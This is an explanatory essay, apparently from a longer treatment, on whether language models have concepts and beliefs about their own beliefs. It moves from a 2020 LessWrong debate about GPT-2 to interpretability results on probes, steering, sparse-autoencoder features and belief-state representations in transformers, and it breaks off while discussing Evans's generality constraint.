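# Do language models have concepts, and what would it take for them to understand their own beliefs?

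## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with some further training. To predict well, a model has to carry information about what it has read so far and about the world the text describes. For example, a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" carries information about where the tower is. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a model that carries and uses such information already has concepts, the components of thought that stand for things, kinds and properties, and with them a sort of understanding. Others also require the model to be able to use a concept in any thought where it would fit, or to have beliefs about its own beliefs as well as about the world.

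### An exchange about GPT-2

Most of the disagreement is already present in a short argument on LessWrong, a web forum for discussion of AI and reasoning. Douglas Summers-Stay posted an essay there called "Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?" on 2 January 2020, according to LessWrong's *GPT* index. OpenAI had released GPT-2, a language model, the year before. Later in 2020, Summers-Stay ran the 157 tests of its successor, GPT-3, that Marcus and Davis published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*.

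The essay was a reply to people who held that GPT-2 was "just huge statistics" and understood nothing. Summers-Stay conceded that GPT-2 has no senses, so it could have at best the understanding one gets from reading. Still, someone who never fought in Vietnam can understand the war abstractly by reading about it, and can show this by defining terms, answering questions in their own words or summarising what happened. With a suitable prompt, GPT-2 could do a fair amount of this.

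To test it, Summers-Stay gave the largest version of GPT-2 the sentence "Indiana Jones ducked as he entered the cave to avoid being decapitated", followed by the beginning of a definition of the last word. The program chose each next piece of text at random from the ten most likely candidates, so repeated runs gave different definitions. These included "to chop off", "cut off" and "to be killed", along with a stray one about the branches of a tree. All the definitions that Summers-Stay listed involve cutting or killing, but only one mentions having a head chopped off. When GPT-2 wrote its own sentences with "decapitate", they also tended to be about killing and seldom about heads. Summers-Stay concluded that GPT-2 had a roughly correct concept of decapitation. The variety of definitions supported this argument because it showed that GPT-2 had other ways of saying the same thing if the most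 likely word was blocked. Summers-Stay thought it reasonable to call whatever lies behind these different wordings an idea.

This evidence is thin, since it consists of a handful of continuations of one prompt, and a good table of which words appear near "decapitated" might do about as well. Summers-Stay also reported a weakness that looks worse for the case than the missing heads. A system that applies its concepts consistently should rate it likelier that people need their air conditioner on a hot day than on a lovely day, and should reverse that order when the sentences say "don't need". On pairs like these, GPT-2 did worse than chance. Summers-Stay thought that GPT-2 connected polar bears to the Arctic through "found in", but did not reliably distinguish between the relation holding and failing to hold. GPT-2 also gave contradictory answers about who was president of the United States.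 One commenter brought up a sentence in which the writer favours recycling because it does nothing for the environment, and is therefore against it. The commenter wanted to reserve the word "understand" for systems that can reason with what they understand.

The most interesting objection, recorded in the forum's *All of Douglas Summers-Stay's Comments + Replies*, came from an anonymous commenter. The commenter first called the essay an attack on a straw man, since GPT-2 merely remixed what it had read. Summers-Stay answered that GPT-2 could form concepts, even original ones, as a three-year-old can. The commenter then conceded that GPT-2 has predictive models, made up of learned knowledge and a changing state that encodes the content of the input, but said that "concept modeling" meant "the ability to reason about this at a meta-level". A system with that ability would understand why it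 has a belief that helps it predict the next word, and would use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

The commenter called equating a belief with a belief about that belief "a type error". The phrase comes from programming, where it means supplying one kind of thing where the program requires another, such as text where it needs a number. The commenter also mentioned quotation, which lets a program treat an expression as an object to examine instead of just evaluating it. The commenter said that understanding requires self-awareness and that GPT-2 had none.

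Summers-Stay conceded at once, saying, "Yeah, you're right." The two largely agreed on what GPT-2 could and couldn't do, but were "just using the word 'understand' differently".

### What the commenter claimed

That was probably too generous. The two did use the word differently, but the commenter had also said several things that do not become true or false by a choice of words. Pulled apart, they are these:

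- A state that helps to predict text is not yet a concept. To have a concept, a system must also be able to reason about that state.
- A belief and a belief about that belief are things of different types.
- Nothing understands without self-awareness.
- GPT-2 has no self-awareness.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A small child may know that the biscuits are in the tin without ever having thought about her own beliefs. Her belief about the biscuits may well differ in type from a belief about that belief, which she hasn't formed, but most people would still say that she understands where the biscuits are. So the difference in type, even if it is real, doesn't show that understanding requires self-awareness, and that claim needs a further argument. The claim about concepts is partly a matter of definition, though definitions can be better or worse, because psychologists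 and philosophers use "concept" to explain how people think.

The remark about GPT-2 is a different kind of claim because it is about one particular program, which is now outdated. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of these debates, describes leading models that match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Many newer models have had extra training in writing out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Even if the commenter was entirely right about GPT-2, we couldn't conclude that the same is true of these models. We would have to test current models, and we need a rough idea of how they work to understand what the tests measure.

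### How a language model predicts text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Its basic task is to assign a probability to every token on the list, given the tokens so far:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high probability of coming next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

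Nearly all current models are transformers, a design in which text passes through a stack of layers. Suppose the text is "The keys to the cabinet" and the next word should be "are", not "is". The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The largest GPT-2 uses 1,600 numbers for each token. The initial vector for "cabinet" is the same as it would be in any other text. The vectors then pass through the layers, of which the largest GPT-2 has 48. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every token, a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. Attention can therefore bring the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. A small network then processes each token's vector separately.

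Neither operation replaces the vector. Each adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + what this step computed from it

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because every step adds to the same total, all later layers can use what an early layer contributes, unless something in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token on its list. It then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In the example, "are" should get a much higher probability than "is".

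An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer while processing one token. Activations change with the text, but the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does with its input, stay fixed after training. In the first stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in trillions of words of text and code. In the second stage, developers turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

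A model's weights and activations together make up its predictive state, which is everything it carries from its training and the text so far that determines its predictions at a given moment. The LessWrong commenter granted GPT-2 both of these, as learned knowledge and a changing state. The philosopher David Chalmers draws a similar distinction for beliefs in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He separates attitudes that are active at a given time, which in a network would be in the activations, from dispositional ones, many of which a person has even while asleep. The natural place to look for dispositional attitudes in a language model is the weights.

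Training a model to predict text doesn't rule out its having concepts or beliefs. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model does nothing but predict because training rewarded only prediction. The second stage of training has aims other than predicting the next token, and the goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. A model trained only to predict text may come to translate between languages, because translating is a good way to predict some texts. But a model can also get the right answer by using a superficial pattern that happens to go with right answers, and then fail when an experimenter changes the wording. We can't tell from good predictions alone how a model produced them, so researchers have developed ways of looking at its activations.

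### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off a model's activations. To find out whether a model's activations distinguish singular from plural subjects, the researcher runs the model on many sentences whose subjects are labeled singular or plural, records the activations at some layer and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. If it still classifies them correctly, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

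A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the later layers may ignore it. Researchers test this by altering the model's activations. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations damaged its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the model's choice of verb form depended on the information the researchers removed.

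Steering is interference of a more constructive kind. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

steered activation = original activation + strength × chosen vector

One common way to get the vector is to record activations for two contrasting sets of texts, such as texts with plural and with singular subjects, and subtract the singular average from the plural average. Adding the vector to the model's activations should push the model towards the plural, and the strength determines how far. A May 2023 post listed on LessWrong describes steering the largest GPT-2 this way. If the output changes as the vector's meaning would suggest, the direction it marks has some causal connection with that meaning. The direction may also have causal connections with other meanings, and adding the vector with too much strength can ruin the text.

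Steering is particularly useful for studying a model's beliefs about its own beliefs. The experimenter knows which internal state they changed and how, so they can check whether the model's reports about itself match the change.

### Beliefs, and beliefs about them

An object-level belief is about the world, such as the belief that Paris is in France. A second-order belief is about a belief, such as the belief that I believe Paris is in France. The truth of the first depends on where Paris is, while the truth of the second depends on whether I believe Paris is in France, so the second could be true even if I were wrong about the geography.

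Whether a language model can have beliefs of either kind is itself in dispute. Millière and Buckner describe positions ranging from rejecting all such talk as a category error to taking it literally, on the grounds that we already describe what models do, such as answering questions, in terms that presuppose beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to discuss the experiments without first settling this dispute. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it, given a suitable scheme of interpretation. Interpretivist philosophers hold that this is all there is to belief. Chalmers adopts their definition for quasi-belief but leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

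Quasi-beliefs still explain behaviour. A model writing a program may use different commands depending on whether it takes the program to be for Linux or Windows. If we say the model quasi-believes it is writing for Linux, we can predict which commands it will use and test that prediction, without deciding whether it really believes anything. Chalmers answers the objection that models are too inconsistent for this by saying that a core of consistency is enough. A model that contradicts itself on a subject from one prompt to the next may have no quasi-belief about that subject, but it can still have many about others.

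Chalmers allows that quasi-beliefs may turn out to be genuine beliefs, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) stresses in discussing how to assess AI systems, so the prefix does not mean "fake". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that one could credit even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked by simple rules, with a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. To Congdon the difference between ELIZA and a current model does not feel like one of degree, and someone eventually has to say whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. That seems right, but it counts against using the term as a final answer, which Chalmers doesn't do. *From cacophony to hierarchy* adds a reason to look beyond behaviour, especially with language models. Developers train them to reproduce the way people talk, so behaviour that would be good evidence of a mental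 state in an animal may be imitation in a model.

Imitation is a bigger worry for second-order beliefs than for object-level ones. A model that replies "Yes, I believe that Paris is in France" can be interpreted as believing that it believes this, which is enough to give it a second-order quasi-belief. But people often write sentences like that, so a program that had learned only how people talk about their beliefs would produce them too. The LessWrong commenter was asking for something harder to achieve. At a minimum, the model's report about its belief would have to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report.

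## The view that a predictive internal state is a concept

Unlike the LessWrong commenter, some philosophers and researchers think a predictive state like GPT-2's can be a concept. On their view, a state becomes a concept through its role among a system's other states, and a system can have the concept of a bridge without thinking about its own thoughts.

### Meaning as a role among other states

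In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that the essential part of the meaning of "postage stamp" lies in how the concept relates to other concepts, such as letters and delivery, rather than in its reference to certain small pieces of gummed paper. They ask us to imagine a country whose stamps are made of clear glass, are too small to see, exist only as online records, or are larger than a house. We have never met such stamps, but we understand that they would be stamps, because people would still pay for them to get something delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can pick out stamps because we know these relations.

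Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. It works particularly well for abstract and technical terms. A physics student learns what "force" means largely by learning that force equals mass times acceleration. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people have without direct grounding in perception.

Text contains many relations of this kind. Piantadosi and Hill hold that once a model assigns a high probability to the claim that people put stamps on letters so that the letters get delivered, it has some important pieces of the concept's role. They conclude that we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to settle whether it has concepts, because its design, training text and training objective can't settle the question. This rules out a quick dismissal of language models, but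 it also means that fluent text isn't enough to show that a model has concepts, since a system might produce it from states with the wrong relations.

Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that conceptual role theorists have traditionally required not just association but also sensitivity to inferences and to the ways concepts combine. A model might link stamps with letters and still fail to infer that a letter without a stamp probably won't arrive. The requirement about combining is close to the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint, under which a thinker who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G.

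### Looking at the relations inside a model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, did roughly what Piantadosi and Hill recommend. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model supplies the word that fits a description. "Moon" is the right answer both for a glowing round thing in the night sky and for the Earth's natural satellite, so the model can't rely on one familiar phrase. Their main model was LLaMA3-70B, which anyone can download and inspect, and most of the concepts were everyday objects. Each prompt began with example descriptions paired with the right words. The model gave exactly the right word 79.51% of the time after one example and 89.45% after 24, and further examples helped little.

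To test whether the model was just looking up words, the researchers included a misleading example that paired the description being tested with a wrong label, such as a capital letter. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word instead. So its response to a description depended on what it had just read about other concepts.

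Xu and colleagues then computed how similar the model's activations for each concept were to those for every other concept. If the model has a stable system of concepts, this table of similarities should stay much the same whatever examples come first. The table's correlation with one from a reference run with 120 examples was 0.800 after one example and 0.970 after 24.

The model's similarities also resembled human ones. They had a correlation of 0.776 with people's similarity ratings for a standard list of word pairs, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. When people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's similarities predicted their choice 52.41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, 43.49% for FastText, and 49.71% for a method with a separate vector for each sense of a word. On the reverse dictionary task,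 66 other models showed similar trends, and larger models generally did better.

The relations survive a change of context, which is good evidence for a conceptual role of some kind. The resemblance to people is more modest, at least for the pictured objects, where the improvement over the sense vectors is under three percentage points. Xu and colleagues also found that models with similarity tables more like LLaMA3-70B's did better on other language and reasoning tasks, though this may be partly because larger models with more training data are better at most things. We also can't tell from a table of similarities which inferences a model will draw.

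### Tracking the same thing under many descriptions

Another argument is based on the function of concepts. A person with a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge can recognise it in a photograph, in the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and in a conversation in Spanish, and can apply what they learned on one occasion to the others. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls this same-tracking. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that an internal state that tracks one thing across many descriptions performs a central function of a concept.

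Their main example is a 2024 discovery by Anthropic researchers in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large set. They hoped that each vector, called a feature, would correspond to something recognisable. One feature became active when the model was given text about the Golden Gate Bridge, including indirect descriptions and text in several languages, and also when it was given pictures of the bridge. To test whether the feature was for bridges in general or for famous landmarks, the researchers checked what else activated it, and found that it reached its highest values only for this bridge.

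A sceptic can answer that the feature merely correlates with the bridge, as smoke correlates with fire without being a concept of fire. Any system that compresses text well will have internal variables that correlate with things in the world. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the model uses the feature. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude brought conversations on any topic back to the bridge, and when asked about its physical form it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

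The experiment shows that the feature can drive what the model writes. But ten times the normal maximum is far outside the model's usual range, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use. The evidence would be stronger if removing the feature made the model worse at questions about the bridge without affecting its other answers. Beckmann and Queloz also discuss whether the feature can be wrong, since one can apply a concept incorrectly. On some theories, a state can misrepresent if its function is to track a particular thing, and it can get that function through a history of selection. Training is arguably such a history, because it keeps the internal states that improve prediction. If so, activating the bridge feature for a chatbot's body would be a mistake by the system's own standard.

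Beckmann and Queloz place features at the bottom of a scheme with three tiers of understanding:

- *Conceptual understanding*: the model connects different appearances of one thing or property through a single feature.
- *State-of-the-world understanding*: the model connects features in ways that match facts, for example linking Michael Jordan with basketball player, and keeps track as the facts change.
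- *Principled understanding*: the model has a compact mechanism that produces many facts, so that it no longer needs to memorise them. A network that has learned a method of adding, for example, can do sums it never saw in training.

The scheme applies to particular tasks. Beckmann and Queloz think it is not very useful to ask whether a model as a whole understands, because the same model can handle some questions with a general mechanism and others with memorised text or a shallow rule of thumb. None of the tiers requires a model to represent its own states, since even principled understanding concerns the facts and what connects them.

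### What a good predictor has to carry

Researchers happened to find the features in Claude, but in some cases we can work out in advance what information a good predictor must keep. Suppose a source produces a string of 1s and 0s and has two hidden states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After each symbol, it stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches. A predictor sees only the symbols, and A and B are equally likely at the start.

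Say the first symbol is a 1. This is evidence for A, and Bayes's rule says how much:

credence in A = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The source may switch before it emits the next symbol, so the credence that it will be in A by then is lower:

credence in A for the next step = 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.69

The probability of another 1 follows from this:

P(next symbol is 1) = 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.2 ≈ 0.68

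We can repeat the three steps for every further symbol:

| Symbols so far | Credence in A at the last symbol | Credence in A for the next step | P(next symbol is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 1, 0 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0, 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order, and the right predictions differ. Counting 1s is therefore not enough.

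If q is the credence in A for the next step, the probability of a 1 is 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q, so different values of q require different predictions. A predictor that was in the same internal state after two strings with different values of q would make the same prediction for both and be wrong about at least one. A predictor that is always right must therefore be in different states whenever q differs. It needs nothing else from the past, because q and the next symbol are enough to compute the next q. Its state must determine q, but the predictor doesn't have to store q as a labelled number and could recompute it from the whole string each time.

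This credence is about the source. When q is 0.69, the source should be in A 69% of the time, and we would check this by looking at the source. The calculation has no term for the predictor. The belief "my credence in A is 0.69" would be about the predictor, but it wouldn't improve the forecast, because the credence is enough to make the forecast. So pressure to predict this source well produces something like an object-level belief but gives no reason to form a second-order one.

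The argument has a gap. Because we can convert q into the probability of a 1 and back, someone could say that the predictor carries only a forecast of the next symbol and nothing about the hidden states. To answer this, we need a source whose hidden states matter in some way that the next symbol doesn't reveal.

### Belief states in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested both kinds of source. They call the list of credences over the hidden states a belief state. For any number of hidden states, the rule for updating it is

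η′ = ηT / (ηT1)

where η is the old belief state, written as a row of numbers, and η′ is the new one. T is a table belonging to the symbol that has just appeared. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits that symbol and moves to state j. The 1 stands for a column of ones, so the bottom of the fraction is a sum, and dividing by it makes the new credences add up to one.

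If a source has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For a source called Mess3, the belief states that arise from all possible strings form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the symbols from this source, with 64 numbers in the residual stream for each token. They used linear regression to estimate the belief states from those numbers, and the estimates formed the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the strings also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which string, the regression put everything at the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce a fractal from just any data.

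In a source called Random-Random-XOR, different belief states can give the same forecast for the next symbol, so it can be used to test whether a network represents more than that forecast. The source emits two random bits, then a third that depends on whether the first two differed, and then starts again. Before either random bit, the best forecast is fifty-fifty, but a predictor that knows which of the two is coming can better predict the symbols after it. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between a network's internal representations of these belief states. The distances closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched the differences in next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31), so this network represented more about the source than a forecast of the next symbol. To see this, they had to combine the activations of all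 layers, because the last layer can discard whatever the next symbol doesn't depend on.

A transformer's attention handles all the earlier tokens at once, whereas the updating rule goes through them one by one. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention carries out a restricted form of Bayesian updating in parallel, and they could predict the resulting patterns in detail.

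The network's belief states also divide into separate parts when the source consists of independent parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent sources into one stream of tokens, with nothing to indicate that there were five. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions (3⁵ − 1), whereas tracking the five sources separately takes only 10. Their trained network used about 10, with a separate set of directions for each source. This matters because we expect a thinker to have separate concepts for separate things. Early in training, the networks tended to track the sources separately even when the sources weren't independent and doing so made the predictions worse.

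All of this involves small networks and artificial symbols, but there is a theoretical argument that something similar should hold for language. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat concepts such as tense or topic as hidden variables that generate text. They prove that, under certain conditions, the final activations of a model trained to predict tokens are approximately a weighted mixture of the log probabilities of those concepts, given the text so far. One condition is that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. They consider this condition mild, but it fails in the two-state example, where a string of 1s and 0s often leaves a lot of doubt about whether the state is A or B.

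Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested the idea on text resembling English. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens Jerpelea switched to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model from scratch on the text. A probe on the smaller model's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the writing model and the switching rule. For a control model, trained on text in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven, the figure was 52%. So most of the success came from recognising the current direction in the text, and a smaller part from having learned how it changes.

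Pretrained models can also track a hidden quantity introduced in a prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers with a fixed average and spread. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the right average and spread, and its activations lay on smooth curves that corresponded to these two quantities. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted average followed quickly. The predicted spread first widened, as it should when a predictor becomes less sure, and took about 300 tokens to settle.

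Belief states that nobody planted are much harder to find. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for them in large pretrained models. A group of features can form the right shape without encoding a mixture of credences, because each feature covers a different part of a shared variable. Only one candidate group had support from both prediction and intervention. We therefore have strong evidence that transformers can form belief states, but only a little evidence about how far large models rely on them in ordinary text.

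### Information that a model doesn't use

Probes can find information that the model ignores, and this known problem affects the experiment that started this research. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) changed the activations of Shai and colleagues' trained Mess3 network along the directions that ordinary regression identifies. The regression recovered the belief states almost perfectly, but the changes had virtually no effect on the network's predictions.

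The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. For each independent direction in the activations, the weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + penalty)

Ordinary regression has no penalty, so if the activations hardly vary along some direction, the denominator is tiny and even a slight chance correlation with the belief state gets an enormous weight. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for more than 90% of the total squared weight. When Emneby and colleagues added a suitable penalty, the probe became about forty times less accurate at reading the belief states. But changing the activations along its directions now moved the predictions mostly as the new beliefs implied, with about a hundred times less error than before. So the original conclusion seems right, since the network uses its belief states, although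 the original probe would not have shown where.

Results from pretrained models are mixed. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models strings from hidden-state sources like the one above. They could read off the belief state in Qwen-3-1.7B, and replacing it with the belief state from another string changed the prediction to suit that string. For sources that require a long memory, the replacement failed in the first few layers, even though the information was already present there. They could also read off the belief state in OLMo-2-1B, but replacing it never worked. Even in Qwen, the state that best explained the predictions was an approximation based on the last few symbols, not the exact result of Bayes's rule. Researchers therefore have to test each model, and sometimes each layer, to find out if the model uses a state they can decode.

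### When such a state is a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for when an internal state that marks sentences as true or false is enough like a belief to be called one. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly right where we would expect the model to be right, since otherwise it couldn't help explain the model's success. Accuracy alone is too weak a requirement because other properties correlate with truth in any usable set of test sentences. One group's probes detected true sentences very well, but none of the sentences contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

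*Coherence* requires beliefs to fit together. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result. Coherence isn't enough by itself either, because an internal state that tracks "most Westerners believe it" would give similar results on most tests of consistency to one that tracks "it is true".

*Uniformity* requires that the model mark truth the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works for plants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit they want this partly for practical reasons, because without it we couldn't read the model's beliefs on subjects where we don't know the answer. They also report some evidence against it. In one study, the direction that separated true statements from false ones differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

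*Use* requires that the state guide what the model writes, as a belief would. If we push the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain.

The researcher checks all four of these standards from outside the system, and none of them requires the system to have second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs. Coherence comes closest because it concerns how beliefs relate to each other, but a system's beliefs can be consistent even if it has no belief about their consistency.

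The credence in the two-state example does well by these standards. It is accurate in a good predictor, the credences in A and B add up to one, and the experiments on Mess3 suggest that a network will use such a state. Uniformity is trivial here because there is only one subject, but in large models it is the standard most in doubt. Behavioural evidence is a little more encouraging. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They concluded that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. We would expect this result if one internal state were responsible for the responses, though it doesn't show that one is.

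In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. These theories explain representation in terms of the information a state carries, its causes, the match between its structure and the world, or the function it has acquired. They are less sure that the models have minds in the everyday sense, which would also require stable dispositions to act on beliefs and desires. Games of strategy provide some evidence of such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence as a whole inconclusive. Their remaining doubt is about these dispositions to act and doesn't involve self-knowledge.

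### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a more basic objection. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether "bat" refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intended, even if everyone around her takes it the other way. They generalise from such cases that marks and sounds could mean anything, and that only a speaker's intentions and beliefs about the language give them a particular meaning. These intentions needn't be conscious, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit ones, so what the models write has no literal meaning.

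One reply is that models inherit the meanings of words from the people who wrote their training text, much as we can refer to the mathematician Peano after just reading his name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's point that to inherit a name, one has to intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor.

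Their case that models lack implicit intentions is weaker. They say a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whatever it means, but this is true only of the initial vector. In later layers, the vectors can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. They also say a model has no memories of places, only of which tokens tend to occur together. That is a claim about the model's internal states, and the bridge feature is evidence against it. On their own account, an implicit belief consists of internal units that correspond to the parts of some system and vary systematically with them. The belief states in the Mess3 network nearly fit that description, with the source as the system.

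The objection exposes a real difficulty for conceptual role theory, which is that a pattern of relations can fit more than one thing. The credence of 0.69 would suit any source with the same statistics as the one in the example, whether a faulty machine or the weather. The credence is presumably about this source because this source produced the symbols, and that is a fact about history rather than about the relations between internal states. A defender of the view can accept this and say that a concept needs both a role and the right history. Many models have such a history through their training text, and it doesn't involve beliefs about themselves.

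### Borrowed maps

Language models learn mostly from text by people who had already sorted the world into categories such as bridges, mammals and prime numbers. A model may have adopted these distinctions without being able to draw any itself. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu 2026) explores this possibility. Wu grants that a model's internal states have meaningful content, affect its output and support new inferences, and then considers two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can answer any question about the map, including questions its maker never thought of. Both then receive reports about which places are connected in a new environment. One system makes a new map and the other keeps using the old one, a difference that no test on the old map could have revealed.

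Wu applies the argument to evidence including Beckmann and Queloz's. A feature that picks out a bridge shows that the model can recognise the bridge, but not whether it could find a new category in unfamiliar examples. Wu doesn't make the ability to find new categories a condition of having concepts. That seems right, because a pupil who learns from a teacher what a mammal is has the concept, even if she could never have worked out the classification herself.

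The experiments on hidden sources also show that a model can form a map without being given a description of what it maps. The transformer trained on Mess3 saw only the source's symbols, never a description of its three states. But training built this map, and Wu insists on distinguishing what a trained model can do from what it could do together with its training. The results from pretrained models are more relevant here because their weights were fixed. The Llama model that read random numbers and the Qwen model that read strings from hidden sources both inferred the statistics of a new source from the prompt alone. However, these sources were simple, and a model with fixed weights keeps what it has inferred only while the text remains in its input.

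## The view that a concept must be usable in any thought

Many philosophers would say that a concept must be usable in many different thoughts. A model can track something well enough to predict it without being able to use that information for anything else. Suppose a language model is continuing a text whose lines all have about the same width. To break each line in the right place, it needs an internal state that counts the characters in the current line. If that state can only trigger line breaks, the model can't use it to work out that this line is longer than the last one. On this view, the state isn't a concept of length, however accurate it is.

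This view requires more than a state that drives one prediction, but it doesn't require thoughts about one's own thoughts, which the LessWrong commenter wanted.

### Taking thoughts apart

The best-known form of the requirement is Evans's generality constraint (1982). Under this constraint, someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is hungry can also think that Anna is hungry and that Ben is tall. The constraint also applies to relations. In an example from Shea's encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (2024), someone with concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think both that Anji loves Bryce and that Bryce loves Anji. She only has to be able to think these thoughts, not believe them. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as the number seven being hungry.

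Evans took the thought that Anna is tall to involve two abilities, one for thinking of Anna and one for thinking of something as tall. If there are two, a thinker should be able to use each without the other. If a creature could think that Anna is tall, but could think nothing else about Anna and couldn't think of anyone else as tall, we would have no reason to divide its state into a part about Anna and a part about being tall.

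Separate parts also let a thinker with concepts of 100 people and 100 properties form 100 × 100 = 10,000 simple thoughts from only 200 parts. A system with one undivided state per thought would need 10,000 states and would have to acquire them one by one. Introducing something new can therefore help show whether a system's thoughts have separate parts. Someone who is told that Zara is a vet can immediately wonder whether Zara is tall or whether Ben is a vet.

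The constraint excludes some simple minds and machines. A frog snaps at small dark things that move. If the state that detects them can only trigger the snap, the frog can't think that there are fewer flies than yesterday, and on Evans's view it has no concept of a fly. Similarly, a spam filter may have a state that reliably marks offers of money, but that state isn't a concept if it can only raise the spam score. A table of 10,000 stored sentences is harder to exclude because it would produce all the right combinations. We would have to look inside it to find that its entries about Anna have no working part in common.

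### Thinking without a prompt

Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, adds a requirement called stimulus independence. A thinker with concepts must be able to combine them in many of the possible ways even when the things she is thinking about aren't present. Camp requires many combinations, not all, which seems sensible because people probably have blind spots too.

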